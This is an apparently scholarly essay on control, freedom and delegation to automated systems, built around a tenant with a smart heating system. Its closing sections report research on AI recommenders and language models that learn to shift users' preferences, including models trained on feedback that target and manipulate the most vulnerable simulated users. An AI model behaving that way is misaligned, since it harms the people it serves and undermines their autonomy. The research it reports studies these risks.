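"What she would have chosen" needs a precise definition, because a helper could otherwise use it to justify almost anything. Pettit ties it to the person as she is now. The patient is actually disposed to refuse the treatment if asked, and the doctors act on that disposition, which he calls her preference. Serving her informed preferences seems different, since those may be the preferences of a person she has not become.

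A preference can also depend on the situation. The tenant may want 19 degrees when she is alone and want her sister to choose when her sister visits. If the flat then warms to 22 for the sister, the tenant's preference still determines the temperature. The same is true when people restrict their own later choices. The tenant might tell the system never to order crisps after ten at night, even if she asks. When it refuses her at eleven, it interferes with what she wants at that moment, but it does so on her instructions.

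*Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (Sugden 1985) argues that Sen's defence of this view of liberty fails. Sugden, Robert Nozick and others had already objected that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. The example of the unconscious patient is weaker evidence than it seems. If she told the doctors last week what she didn't want, she made a choice then, and someone who thinks that only choices matter can say that her liberty lay in giving the instruction. A better test is a patient who never said anything but whose friends all know what she would want. Most people would probably still want the doctors to respect her wishes, but it is less clear whether they would say that she *controls* her treatment. The tenant has a stronger claim to control than this second patient, because she has at least told the system something.

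### Why getting what you want is not enough

Pettit's first condition is that a person must get what she prefers *because* she prefers it. She has no control if her preference merely happens to be satisfied, even routinely. But Pettit allows several ways of meeting this condition. Those who act for her may follow what she tells them now or what she told them in the past. They may guess what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess badly. They may even follow the preferences of someone similar, provided she accepts this only because it gets her what she wants.

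A system that infers a tenant's preferences from her behaviour could in principle leave her in control, even if she never states them, as long as something reliably punished the system, or the company behind it, for getting them wrong. But it would be odd to call this control if she had no way to dismiss anyone for guessing wrong.

The second condition is that her preference must be decisive *whatever its content*. The argument for it runs as follows:

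1. Nobody can become free just by changing what she wants.
2. Suppose it were enough for freedom that a person gets the thing she prefers, even if she would not have got the alternative had she preferred that. Then a prisoner who would rather be at large could make himself free by coming to want to be in prison.
3. So it is not enough. To be free with regard to two options, a person must get the first if she prefers the first and the second if she prefers the second.

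Sen accepts this condition explicitly. He notes that standard consumer theory judges a set of options only by the best one in it, so that taking away all the others costs the consumer nothing. Anyone who cares about freedom in his sense has to reject that. If the tenant's system can buy only lentils and she likes lentils, consumer theory finds no loss, but Sen does. (Whether a taste for lentils is still her own if she acquired it because nothing else came is a further matter.)

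Pettit adds the third condition, which Sen never states: a person's preference must be decisive *whether or not powerful people are well disposed towards her*. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, treats the two men's ideas of freedom as distinct. Pettit's argument has the same form as the one about the prisoner. Someone who is always on the wrong side of her masters faces their constant interference in her life. She could learn to like them, or become more willing to flatter them or hide what she is doing, and they would then leave her alone. If being left alone were enough for freedom, she would have made herself free by accepting flattery and deceit as a way of life.

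This second argument is less clear-cut than the first, because someone who successfully flatters her master can then do more, whereas the prisoner who comes to like prison changes only his own preferences. Suppose the tenant's landlord allows temperatures above 20 degrees only to tenants who leave him five-star reviews. A tenant who writes one gets a warmer flat, much as if she had paid for it. Part of Pettit's answer is that such gains are fragile, since a master can withdraw his favour on a whim. But some masters are reliable, and Pettit doesn't want to call their subjects free either.

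Pettit's example of a reliable master is a ruler with a huge oil income who decides, perhaps idly, to spend it on his poorest subjects. He pays for food centres, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best foreign hospitals. Nobody has to use any of it, so people get these things if and only if they want them. Even assuming that the ruler will very probably continue, Pettit thinks something is missing, because nothing binds the ruler to do so. He adds that people could improve their prospects further by fawning on the ruler's family and favourites, which he expects most readers to find repellent.

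Pettit argues that a person's preference isn't *sufficient* to settle a matter if it also needs someone's favour. The ruler's subjects decide whether to take the helicopter, but their decision counts only if he lets it. This is a better objection than fragility, which can't be the problem if the ruler is as dependable as the story says.

Pettit doubts that, in practice, a guaranteed outcome with no way to opt out could meet the third condition while failing the second. Somebody must have the power to stop people opting out, and whoever has it can presumably also stop them opting in, so people would have to keep that person happy.

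### Varying the tenant and varying the company

All three conditions fit into one formula. Let $p$ be the tenant's preference, $c$ the will of whoever runs the system, and $f(p, c)$ what the system then does. Let $t(p)$ be the option that $p$ ranks first. If her actual preference is $p_0$ and the company's actual will is $c_0$, she gets what she wants when

$$f(p_0, c_0) = t(p_0)$$

Her preference is decisive only when

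$$f(p, c) = t(p) \quad \text{for every relevant } p \text{ and every relevant } c$$

The notation is new, but the idea of varying both parties' preferences comes from *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019). The paper defends the republican view of freedom, which holds that a person is free to the extent that nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in her choices. Her protection must therefore hold whatever she prefers and, "more importantly", whatever the powerful party prefers.

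Suppose the tenant likes 19 degrees, and consider four heating systems. The first was set to 19 at the factory and cannot be changed. The second provides any temperature requested up to 20 degrees, and provides 20 if the request is higher. The third provides whatever temperature is requested until the company changes its policy, and would then hold the flat at 17 to save energy. The fourth provides any requested temperature the boiler can reach, and the company cannot stop it.

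| Heating | She wants 19, policy unchanged | She wants 22, policy unchanged | She wants 19, company wants 17 | She wants 22, company wants 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Obeys only cheap requests | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Obeys until the policy changes | 19 | 22 | 17 | 17 |
| Obeys robustly | 19 | 22 | 19 | 22 |

As long as she wants 19 degrees and the company does nothing, all four thermometers read the same. She could live with any of them for years and have no complaint, and she couldn't tell from a record of past temperatures which one she had.

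The sealed system at least protects her from the company, since nobody can change it, but her preference has no effect on it. The second system is harder to spot because it does respond to her, and would give her 17 if she asked for 17. But it follows her requests only within a range that suits somebody else's budget, and she may never learn where that range ends. Such a limit needn't be sinister, and an honest vendor could show it on the display. She would then know about it, but her preference for 22 would still not be decisive.

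The third system passes every test the tenant could run by herself. She can ask for 16, 19 or 22 and watch the temperature follow, but she has no way to test what would happen if the company changed its mind. Products like this are very common, since a vendor that can update its software remotely can usually change what a request does.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) discusses an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. He says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with her boss's permission. The tenant with the third system likewise sets the temperature with permission.

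We need to vary $p$ and $c$ together as well as one at a time. Suppose she wants the heating at 19, and the vendor obeys every request today, but its next owner would cap the heating at 20. If only her wish changes, to 22, she gets 22. If only the owner changes, she still gets 19, but only because 19 happens to be below the cap. She loses out only if both change, so an inspector who tried each change separately would pass the system.

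### How much protection counts

Nobody can protect the tenant against every possible change in the company's will, because a determined company could break the law or have the cables cut. If "every $c$" meant every possible will, no system with an owner would pass the test.

Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible. They want the chance of interference to be as low as possible *in each scenario*, including those where the powerful party would like to interfere, however unlikely such a scenario may be. Some made-up numbers show how this differs from simply making a bad outcome unlikely. Company A is kind. There is a 1% chance that it will ever want to cut the tenant's heating, but nothing would stop it. Company B is greedier, with a 20% chance of wanting to cut it, but the tenant's contract would stop it 95% of the time. In both cases the chance that she keeps her heating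 is 99%:

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99 \qquad\qquad 0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.99$$

Someone who cares only about staying warm has no reason to prefer either company. On the republican view, B leaves the tenant much freer, because if B wanted to cut her heating, she would still have a 95% chance of keeping it, whereas with A she would have none.

Lovett and Pettit propose the "eyeball test" as a rough measure of adequate protection. It asks whether people can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Pettit adds that protection doesn't always require a law. Social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may visibly be enough to restrain the powerful, and protection against trivial penalties may be unnecessary. For the tenant, the test might be whether she could complain about the landlord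 to the local paper without wondering if her flat would be cold that week.

People need more than a written promise to be in control. List (2005), in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes what a law permits from what is socially possible. A law against theft makes theft impermissible, but on a street with no police many thefts remain possible. Regular patrols might change that, and the law "rules" there only if they do. Similarly, a lease can require the company to follow the tenant's requests, but something else would have to stop the company from ignoring them, such as an inspector with access to the software, or a controller in the flat that the company can't reach from outside.

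List also describes a trade-off between scope (how many choices a person is free to make) and robustness (how secure that freedom is). Liberals who understand freedom as the absence of actual interference can give up some of either. Republicans build robustness into their definition of freedom, so it seems they can only reduce the number of choices. Having fewer protected choices may be tolerable in a home, because Pettit demands secure protection only for choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs and moving house. Setting the temperature of one's bedroom plausibly belongs among these, unlike the choice of music in the lift.

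Thomas Simpson has objected that, on the republican view, everyone is always unfree, because for almost any choice some group of people *could* band together and interfere with it, whatever the law says. Lovett and Pettit reply that not every collection of people who might form a team has the ability to act as one. All the engineers at the vendor could conspire against one tenant, but they have no arrangement for doing so. The vendor's product manager is a more serious worry, because they can readily change the heating policy.

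The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks instead that the main complaint about living under someone's power is being *subordinate*, or beneath another person in a hierarchy. As Pettit describes it, subordination holds only between individual people in a real relationship, and only if someone registers it, for example by using the power or submitting to it. The tenant could then be subordinate to her landlord, but not to a company or to anyone whose power neither side had acted on or noticed. A company can dominate someone in Pettit's sense without that person ever knowing. Pettit's idea is therefore more useful for automated environments, where the party that can change the system is often an organisation the tenant has never dealt with.

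### When the preference is vague

The formula assumes that the tenant ranks one option first. That works for "19 degrees", but many plans fit "comfortable, cheap, healthy". Let $T(p)$ be the set of all plans that fit her words. The system might choose a plan from $T(p)$ no matter what the company wants, but the company's wishes could still determine *which* of those plans she gets.

Sometimes that is harmless. Pettit counts two ways of doing something as the same option if no difference between them matters to the person, or would ordinarily count as mattering. Someone who writes to a newspaper doesn't usually care whether she sends a letter or an email. The tenant probably doesn't care which of two identical brands of oats arrives either, so the company takes no decision away from her by picking the one that pays it a commission.

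She does care about the difference between the warm plan and the frugal one. If new management could change the weights and so move her from one plan to the other, the company decides that part of the outcome. The vaguer her statement is, the more the company can decide without disobeying her.

### Stepping in only when something goes wrong

So far the tenant's preference has guided the system all the time. Pettit thinks this isn't necessary for control. People can have *virtual control* over an arrangement that runs without them if they would step in once it stopped matching their preferences. Pettit returned to the idea in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009), where he treats the distinction between active and virtual control as independent of the one between direct and indirect control. Someone who buys the same bread every week out of habit, but would stop if it got worse, has direct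 but virtual control. Someone who has a housekeeper buy the bread, and would object only if it were bad, has control that is both indirect and virtual.

The mechanism is clearest in an earlier paper, Pettit's *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), which asks how economists can explain behaviour by self-interest when people mostly act out of habit, friendship or custom. Pettit answers that people run on a kind of autopilot until "alarm bells" warn them that this may seriously harm their interests. Then they consider their own advantage and usually act on it. He compares self-interest to posts beside the path of a rolling ball. The posts do nothing while the ball rolls straight. They don't explain why it started rolling or why it is rolling straight now, but they do explain why it would return to its line if knocked off course.

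A tenant with virtual control would be like the posts. She didn't set the flat to 19 degrees, and perhaps nobody asked her, but if it drifted to 16 she would notice and have it corrected. This is a real and convenient form of control. But she safeguards the temperature without being the one who decides it, so it would be misleading to describe a comfortable temperature as her choice.

Virtual control is also demanding, first because the tenant needs signals that something may be wrong. Pettit mentions several that could set off the alarm for self-interest, such as an unfamiliar situation, one that has gone badly for a person before, the discovery that her peers are doing better, or behaviour that changes while the circumstances stay the same. Some of these carry over to the flat. The tenant can feel a cold room, and a neighbour's lower bill might make her suspicious about how the system handles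 "cheap". But she can't accurately taste how much salt is in her soup, or see from the screen that the system has left out a news story. Someone could therefore have virtual control of her heating and almost none of her news, even though the same system manages both.

The tenant's threshold for reacting also matters. Pettit expects people to become alarmed at different points, and changes below that point can go unchecked. If the heating slips by a tenth of a degree a week, it takes twenty weeks to fall from 19 to 17, and a tenant who compares each week only with the one before may never react. A display of the temperature she originally asked for would help her more than a better sense of cold.

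She also needs the power to change the arrangement. Pettit says that if results stop matching her preference, she reviews the arrangement and suitable revisions follow. If her complaint goes to a company that can ignore it, the revision depends on the company's favour, and the third condition fails when she needs it.

Finally, Pettit's description requires that she go along with the arrangement *only because* it serves her preference. This excludes a tenant who keeps the system because her lease requires it or because she can't afford to move. She would stay silent whether or not the system suited her, so her silence isn't evidence that she is in control.

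Other people can do some of the monitoring. Pettit lists three ways in which citizens control a government without deciding what it does: the government fears their reaction, activists who resemble or represent them put pressure on it, or regulations ensure that those who govern also lose when citizens do. A heating vendor might fear losing customers, face a tenants' association, or have to use its own product in its offices. But these controls work only for preferences that many people share. Pettit assumes this of the police, who serve his wish not to be mugged because nearly everyone has the same wish. Market pressure may well keep the tenant's flat above freezing, but it will do little for her if she is the only customer who likes to sleep at 14 degrees.

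### Can delegating increase control?

In *The Control Paradox* (2020), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci observes that people often introduce new technology to gain more control over a task, and then fear that it is taking control away from them. He finds the same pattern in politics, where citizens delegate power to representatives in order to govern themselves better, and many then feel powerless and neglected. He suggests that a better understanding of delegation might help. In an earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), he argues that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear machines, and that people need to work out how far they can sustainably delegate.

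The formula shows how both halves of the paradox can be true. A manual radiator valve has no $c$, because the room's temperature depends on the tenant's hand and the boiler, and no policy change at a software company can affect it. But she can't adjust the valve while she is asleep. When she hands the heating to a system, many more of her wishes can affect what happens, which is a real gain in control. A company's wishes can then affect it too.

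One chapter of Di Nucci's book is about smartphones, and its title includes the phrase "from empowerment to surveillance" and mentions both local and global control. Similarly, in the flat, the tenant gains control over one bedroom, while the vendor gains some control over every bedroom it heats and a record of when each tenant sleeps.

Much then depends on small practical details, such as whether the landlord leaves the old valve working. If he does, the tenant can let the system run the heating and still override it by hand, whatever the company decides. If he removes the valve, the system will carry out more of her wishes than the valve could, but only as long as the company allows it.

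## If people get what they want, does control still matter?

Suppose the tenant's system never makes a mistake. The flat is as warm as she likes, the food suits her, the bill is low, and she would change nothing. A sceptic could say that she already has everything worth having, and that if the landlord put the old radiator valve back, she would have an extra chore and might make the room less comfortable.

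The sceptic has a point, because most everyday arguments for control are about risk. The system might misunderstand her, the vendor might change its policy, or she might fall ill and need something new. These are good reasons to want control over a real system, but only because she might not keep getting what she wants. If control matters even when she does, it must matter for another reason.

### Cohen's athletic objection

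Cohen (1994), in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, distinguished two values in the successful exercise of freedom: that the world conforms to a person's will, and that she brings this about. He thought the second sometimes matters little. The tenant at breakfast gets plenty of what they want but does almost nothing to bring it about.

Cohen, a political philosopher, criticised Sen's proposal to judge how people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning their real opportunities to do or be valuable things, such as being well fed. He agreed with Sen that it isn't enough to count people's possessions or their pleasure. But food nourishes a baby, who exercises no capability, and an adult may stay healthy because there is no malaria where she lives. Cohen complained that Sen had an "athletic" picture of well-being, in which people benefit only from what they achieve for themselves.

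Sen answered that he had never intended this, and that other people's actions can add to a person's freedom. Pettit defends Sen, arguing that Cohen mistook freedom for active choice. In Pettit's view, a person only needs her preference to be decisive, so the tenant can be free while lying in bed. He also thinks Cohen overlooks dependence, because Cohen counts whatever a person has as something she has access to, even if it depends on someone's whim. Pettit expects few people to accept this once they consider his example of the oil-rich ruler. He puts less weight on the argument that people should be able to refuse a benefit, since critics can call being able to refuse a luxury if it leaves some people hungry.

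This still doesn't refute the sceptic. Pettit has shown that the tenant isn't free even if the favour never runs out and she never has to flatter anyone for it, but the sceptic can accept that and ask what she is missing.

Olsaretti (2005) tries to connect freedom to well-being more directly. On her view, a valuable activity or state improves someone's life only if that person endorses it, and people are more likely to endorse what they were free to refuse. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, objects that this makes freedom a mere means. Endorsement in Olsaretti's sense requires only that nobody forces the benefit on a person, so a brainwashed person's approval may count. If brainwashing produced endorsement more reliably than freedom does, the case for freedom would disappear.

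Begon's own reply to Cohen is the most convincing of these, partly because she concedes so much. She accepts that benefits people merely receive can improve their lives. She agrees with him that freedom requires control, and finds it odd to say that someone becomes freer whenever something nice happens to her. But she uses capabilities to explain what governments owe people, which is a different question from what makes a life go well. We can be glad when the world happens to suit us and still not want a government that arranges things to suit us without asking. Such a government insults even the citizens who would have voted for its policies, because it doesn't treat them as people who can decide.

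Begon discusses governments, not landlords, but a landlord can insult a tenant in the same way. He does so if he assumes that an adult can't be trusted to choose her own bedroom temperature, even if he gets the temperature right.

The tenant may not have to do anything herself to avoid the insult. Begon discusses a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she wants because other people help her. Unlike Sen, Begon distinguishes between kind volunteers and helpers who must obey the woman, because volunteers may stop coming. She adds that machines could replace the helpers who must obey. So a machine that acts on a person's word can give her the kind of control Begon wants governments to protect. But Begon also wants choices to be uncoerced, informed and carefully considered, and three adjectives given on moving day may not count as carefully considered.

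### Scanlon's three values of choice

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) gives three reasons people want outcomes to depend on their choices, only one of which is about getting better outcomes.

Choice has *instrumental* value when it leads to results the person will like. Someone who orders her own dinner will probably enjoy it more than if a stranger had ordered for her, though less reliably if she is drunk or doesn't know the cuisine. Stating a preference preserves this value as long as her words convey what she would enjoy. In the sceptic's example, choosing for herself adds no instrumental value, and may even make her worse off if the system predicts her tastes better than she does.

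Choices have *representative* value when people want the results, such as the presents they give or the pictures on their walls, to reflect their own taste, memories and feelings. Suppose the tenant asks her system for "something thoughtful" for her sister's birthday. The sister may love the present, but it reflects little of the tenant. If she instead asks for the green scarf her sister tried on in Lisbon, the present reflects her memory even though a machine orders it. So a stated preference can preserve representative value, but the vaguer it is, the less it preserves, even if the result is just as pleasing.

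The third value is *symbolic*. Where adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them suggests that she is incompetent or has a lower standing. In Scanlon's example, having one's parents choose one's spouse may be demeaning where most people choose their own, but it need not be where arranged marriages are the custom. Similarly, the tenant has little reason to feel insulted if every flat in the city runs on stated preferences, but she has good reason to if the landlord removes the valves only from the flats of people on benefits, even if she is comfortable.

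For heating, the representative value is close to zero, since few people use room temperature to express themselves. The sceptic is therefore mostly right about the thermostat, as long as the tenant isn't singled out, but much less so about presents, pictures on the wall, or a letter to a friend.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument that satisfaction isn't all that matters. In the thought experiment, a person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. He thought we want to *do* certain things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

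Nozick's user has a good deal of control, so his example is hard to read as an argument for it. She selects her experiences in advance, and every two years she comes out of the tank to select the next two years' worth, so she too lives by stating preferences. But she hasn't actually written the novel or made the friend she experiences. The example shows that "she is satisfied" can mean either that she feels content or that what she wants has actually happened. The tenant's flat really is warm, so the example doesn't count against her heating. Her news is more worrying, since a tenant who asks for news that won't upset her could end up content but badly wrong about the world.

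People may also be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the lives they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When they knew nothing about their real lives, only about half wanted to leave.

Nozick's less famous *result machine* is closer to the tenant's situation. It produces in the real world whatever results its user would have produced. Her preferences determine what happens, yet Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. His worry is plausible for raising a child, but much less so for washing up. In either case, the machine takes away only the activity and leaves her indirect control intact. Someone who is disturbed by it has a reason to want more from life than control, but hasn't shown that stating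 preferences fails to provide control.

### Help that cancels out effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raises a different problem in his 2009 blog post *Free to Optimize*. He imagines a very powerful AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it hands you $250. You seem to have earned almost all of the money. But if the AI would have topped up any smaller amount as well, your work made no difference to the total. If $e$ is what you earn, up to a million, then

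$$\text{top-up: } e + (1{,}000{,}000 - e) = 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad\qquad \text{flat gift: } e + 1{,}000{,}000$$

If the second AI gives you a flat million dollars, each dollar you earn still adds a dollar to what you have. This AI gives you 4,000 times as much money as the first and interferes less with your life. How much a helper does for someone is therefore a poor guide to how much control it takes away.

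A system can cancel out the tenant's efforts even while it follows her stated preference. Suppose that by "healthy" she meant keeping her weight steady, and the system plans her meals accordingly. In spring she takes up running to lose a few kilos, and the system adds the calories back. What she told the system still determines her weight, so her running doesn't change it. She could correct this in one sentence if she realised what was happening.

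Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that it seems strange to care how an AI decided to hand over $250 if it would be the same $250 either way. A commenter suggests the simpler formulation that what matters is how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less hard. This seems right, and it makes the wish for control much less mysterious, because the wish is then about what your actions can change. But Yudkowsky doesn't think the wish applies to everything, and says he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured cancer. Someone who doesn't mind being steered will find little in the post to change her mind.

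He also worries that people stop using their own strength when they believe help is reliable, and compares them to children with enormous trust funds. He admits that not every such child turns out badly, so the comparison is only weak evidence about what automated homes do to people.

His suggested solution is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to plan around. People fly aeroplanes by learning how gravity works and using it, not by praying to it, and saying "comfortable, cheap, healthy" to a system that works out a new plan every morning is rather like praying. A fixed rule, such as 19 degrees until the month's bill reaches £100 and 17 after that, would serve the tenant worse on some nights, but she could decide to save heating for the week her sister visits. Another commenter doubts that the rules we would want could be that simple. They probably couldn't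 be for a whole household, but they could be for a boiler.

### Declining to choose

Even people who value control may not want more choices. Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) lists several ways an extra option can hurt, although economists often assume it can't because people can ignore it. Choosing takes time and information. New options also bring new responsibility, because people can be blamed for not choosing differently. Parents who can test a pregnancy for a disability, for example, may have to answer for a child's condition in a way earlier parents didn't. Options also invite pressure from other people. For instance, a cashier who can open the safe is in more danger from robbers than one who can't.

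In automated homes, giving people more choices can expose them to blame. If a vendor gives a tenant forty heating settings and her bill doubles, the vendor can tell her that she picked the wrong ones, even though the extra settings may not have made her any better able to keep the bill down.

Dworkin still thinks choice has value. It matters to him that others recognise a person as capable of determining her own life, and a person who never got to choose anything would hardly have that recognition. But this is a reason to have some choices, and it doesn't mean that each additional one is an improvement.

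In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people often decide, sensibly, to let someone else decide. An official or company that forces them to choose anyway, in the name of their autonomy, overrides that decision, and Sunstein regards this as a form of paternalism. He still favours asking people when their tastes differ widely, when whoever would decide for them is ignorant or self-interested, or when they would learn something useful by choosing.

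Sunstein's argument works well for someone who could have had a manual valve but chose not to bother with one. It doesn't work for the tenant, because the landlord chose the system before she arrived and nobody asked her whether she wanted to stop choosing. She might well have agreed, but Sunstein's defence depends on her having made that decision herself. She would also need a way to change her mind, since otherwise one choice in September could remove hundreds of later ones.

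### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure whether people value control apart from what it gets them. In an experiment reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), participants could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to another person. Whoever held the right picked a project and decided how much costly effort to put in, and more effort meant a better chance of success. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before handing over the right. At that minimum, a participant should be indifferent between deciding and delegating, and each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Participants later put a cash value on both gambles, with no decision right attached.

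Suppose, for example, that someone is only just willing to delegate a decision. If she later values the gamble she would get by delegating at £14 and the one she would get by deciding at £12, then making the decision herself was worth £2 to her. On average, participants valued the delegation gamble 16.7% more highly than the control gamble, and a large majority put some positive value on the right to decide itself. Since the same person valued both gambles, a general dislike of risk doesn't explain the gap.

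In *The Control Premium*, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let participants choose whether their payment would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different question. They separately asked participants how likely each answer was to be correct. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because the comparison already uses participants' own estimates of how likely they were to be right.

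These results complicate the sceptic's example. If the tenant is like most of these participants, she wants to be the one who decides, so a system that leaves her nothing to decide can't give her everything she wants. The sceptic can fairly reply that this is one want among many and that people trade it for money, but the sceptic still has to count it when judging whether she is satisfied.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives for valuing control: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. This challenges the view that stating a preference is as good as making a choice. A machine that no company could interfere with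 would satisfy people who mainly wanted independence from others, but even a perfectly obedient machine may not satisfy people who want to rely on themselves.

The two experiments from 2014 don't settle this, because the person who took over wasn't carrying out the participant's instructions. In one experiment that person had interests of their own, and in the other they were answering a quiz question. A closer test would let participants set the goal, such as how much risk to accept, and then choose between paying to place the bets themselves and leaving them to a machine bound to follow that goal. If participants stopped paying, that would suggest that stating a preference gives people most of what they value in control. If they kept paying, the tenant might reasonably want her valve back even though the room is already warm.

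## What if the environment shapes the preferences?

Getting her radiator valve back would do less for the tenant if two winters in the flat had already changed what temperature she wants. Her system acts on her stated preferences, but it may also have helped to form them. The worry is easier to assess as an argument:

1. A person controls an outcome by stating preferences only if the preferences are her own.
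2. The environment helps to form the preferences that people state in it.
3. Preferences that the environment has helped to form are not fully a person's own.
4. So when a system obeys people's preferences, some of the control may go back to whoever runs the environment.

The earlier formula for decisive preferences, which requires the system to do what the tenant ranks first, $t(p)$, doesn't detect this problem. Suppose her preference depends partly on what the company wants, $c$, and partly on everything else in her life, $x$, so that $p = g(c, x)$. Then

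$$f(p, c) = t(p) = t(g(c, x))$$

The system does exactly what she asks, but if the company wanted something different, she might ask for something different, and the flat would change. How much control she loses this way depends on how strongly $c$ affects $g$, which researchers can try to measure.

The first premise is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are one's own. Someone hypnotised into wanting to drive to Leeds still controls the car. A tenant who has come to like 18 degrees still controls the thermostat, in the sense that it would change if she asked. But people usually want more from control. A picture on her wall doesn't express her taste if the vendor gave her that taste, and Fischer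 and Ravizza hold that a person isn't responsible for what brainwashing makes her do. So the premise is plausible for *meaningful* control, even though it is false for control of a thermostat.

### How preferences come to fit the environment

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which form or change to fit what is available. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought this usually happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to be content with what one has. Pettit's example of a prisoner who comes to want to be in prison shows that people can't become free by adapting their preferences, but it is harder to tell whose preferences have adapted.

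A tenant whose flat has never been warmer than 18 degrees may call 18 comfortable because she has adapted to having nothing warmer, or because she has discovered that she sleeps better in a cool room. Elster suggested that adaptation tends to reverse when the options change, whereas learning doesn't. So the system could offer her 21 degrees for a fortnight. If she tries it and still asks for 18, she has probably learned that she prefers a cooler room. If she never wants to go back, she probably found 18 comfortable only because she couldn't have more. The test isn't perfect, since a fortnight at 21 could also create a new habit.

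People also construct preferences while answering a question. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4, and the riskier one a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but, when asked to price each one, put a higher price on the riskier bet. Choosing seems to draw attention to the odds, and pricing to the size of the prize.

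The tenant might likewise choose "cheaper" when the system asks whether she would rather be warmer or save money, but name a generous sum when it asks what two extra degrees are worth to her. A company that knew this could pick the question that produced the answer it wanted. She may not have had a preference before the question, in which case the company hasn't distorted one, and a more neutral question wouldn't uncover one.

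In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) add that actions can create preferences as well as reveal them. After eating lentils for a month, the tenant may decide that she is someone who likes them.

They are mainly concerned with a third way, in which a system does better at its task by changing its users. A recommender that has to predict what people will click can improve its predictions by learning about them, or by making them more predictable. Nobody at the company has to intend the second. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the incentive with Bob, whose system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first one costs the system 100 points. But it turns him into a believer, and from then on each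 one earns 100. If leaving him alone earns nothing, then over $H$ steps the system collects

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

which is more than zero once there are at least three steps. A system that plans that far ahead does best by converting Bob, even though it scores every step by what he wants at that step.

The incentive has since appeared in trained models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate that 2% while behaving normally with the rest.

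One might hope to remove the incentive by scoring the system against a better choice of preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards, and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Five of them look like this in the flat:

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the tenant had on moving day | It holds her to tastes she has outgrown, and may steer her back to them |
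| Those she has when she moves out | Anything that leaves her content counts as success, however it was done |
| Those she has in the next moment | It offers things she enjoys at once and soon regrets, like clickbait |
| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her develop better ones |
| All those she might come to have, if every one favours the plan over having no system | Often it may do nothing at all |

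### How far do AI systems move people?

An incentive to change people's preferences matters little if systems are bad at changing them. The best field evidence on feeds comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed only posts from followed accounts. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no detectable effect.

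The proposed explanation, which closely fits the argument above, is that the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists and some people chose to follow those accounts. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although that estimate comes from a small subsample. Someone who turned the algorithm off to see only what she had asked for would still be influenced by it, through the accounts she had chosen to follow. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people had picked their original feed and the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The experiment also had no detectable effect on which party people supported.

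Researchers can also mistake a change in the recommender for a change in people's preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign for a social good made people use the platform more, even after the campaign had ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds. So people may keep watching something new because the system's model of them has changed, even if their tastes are much the same.

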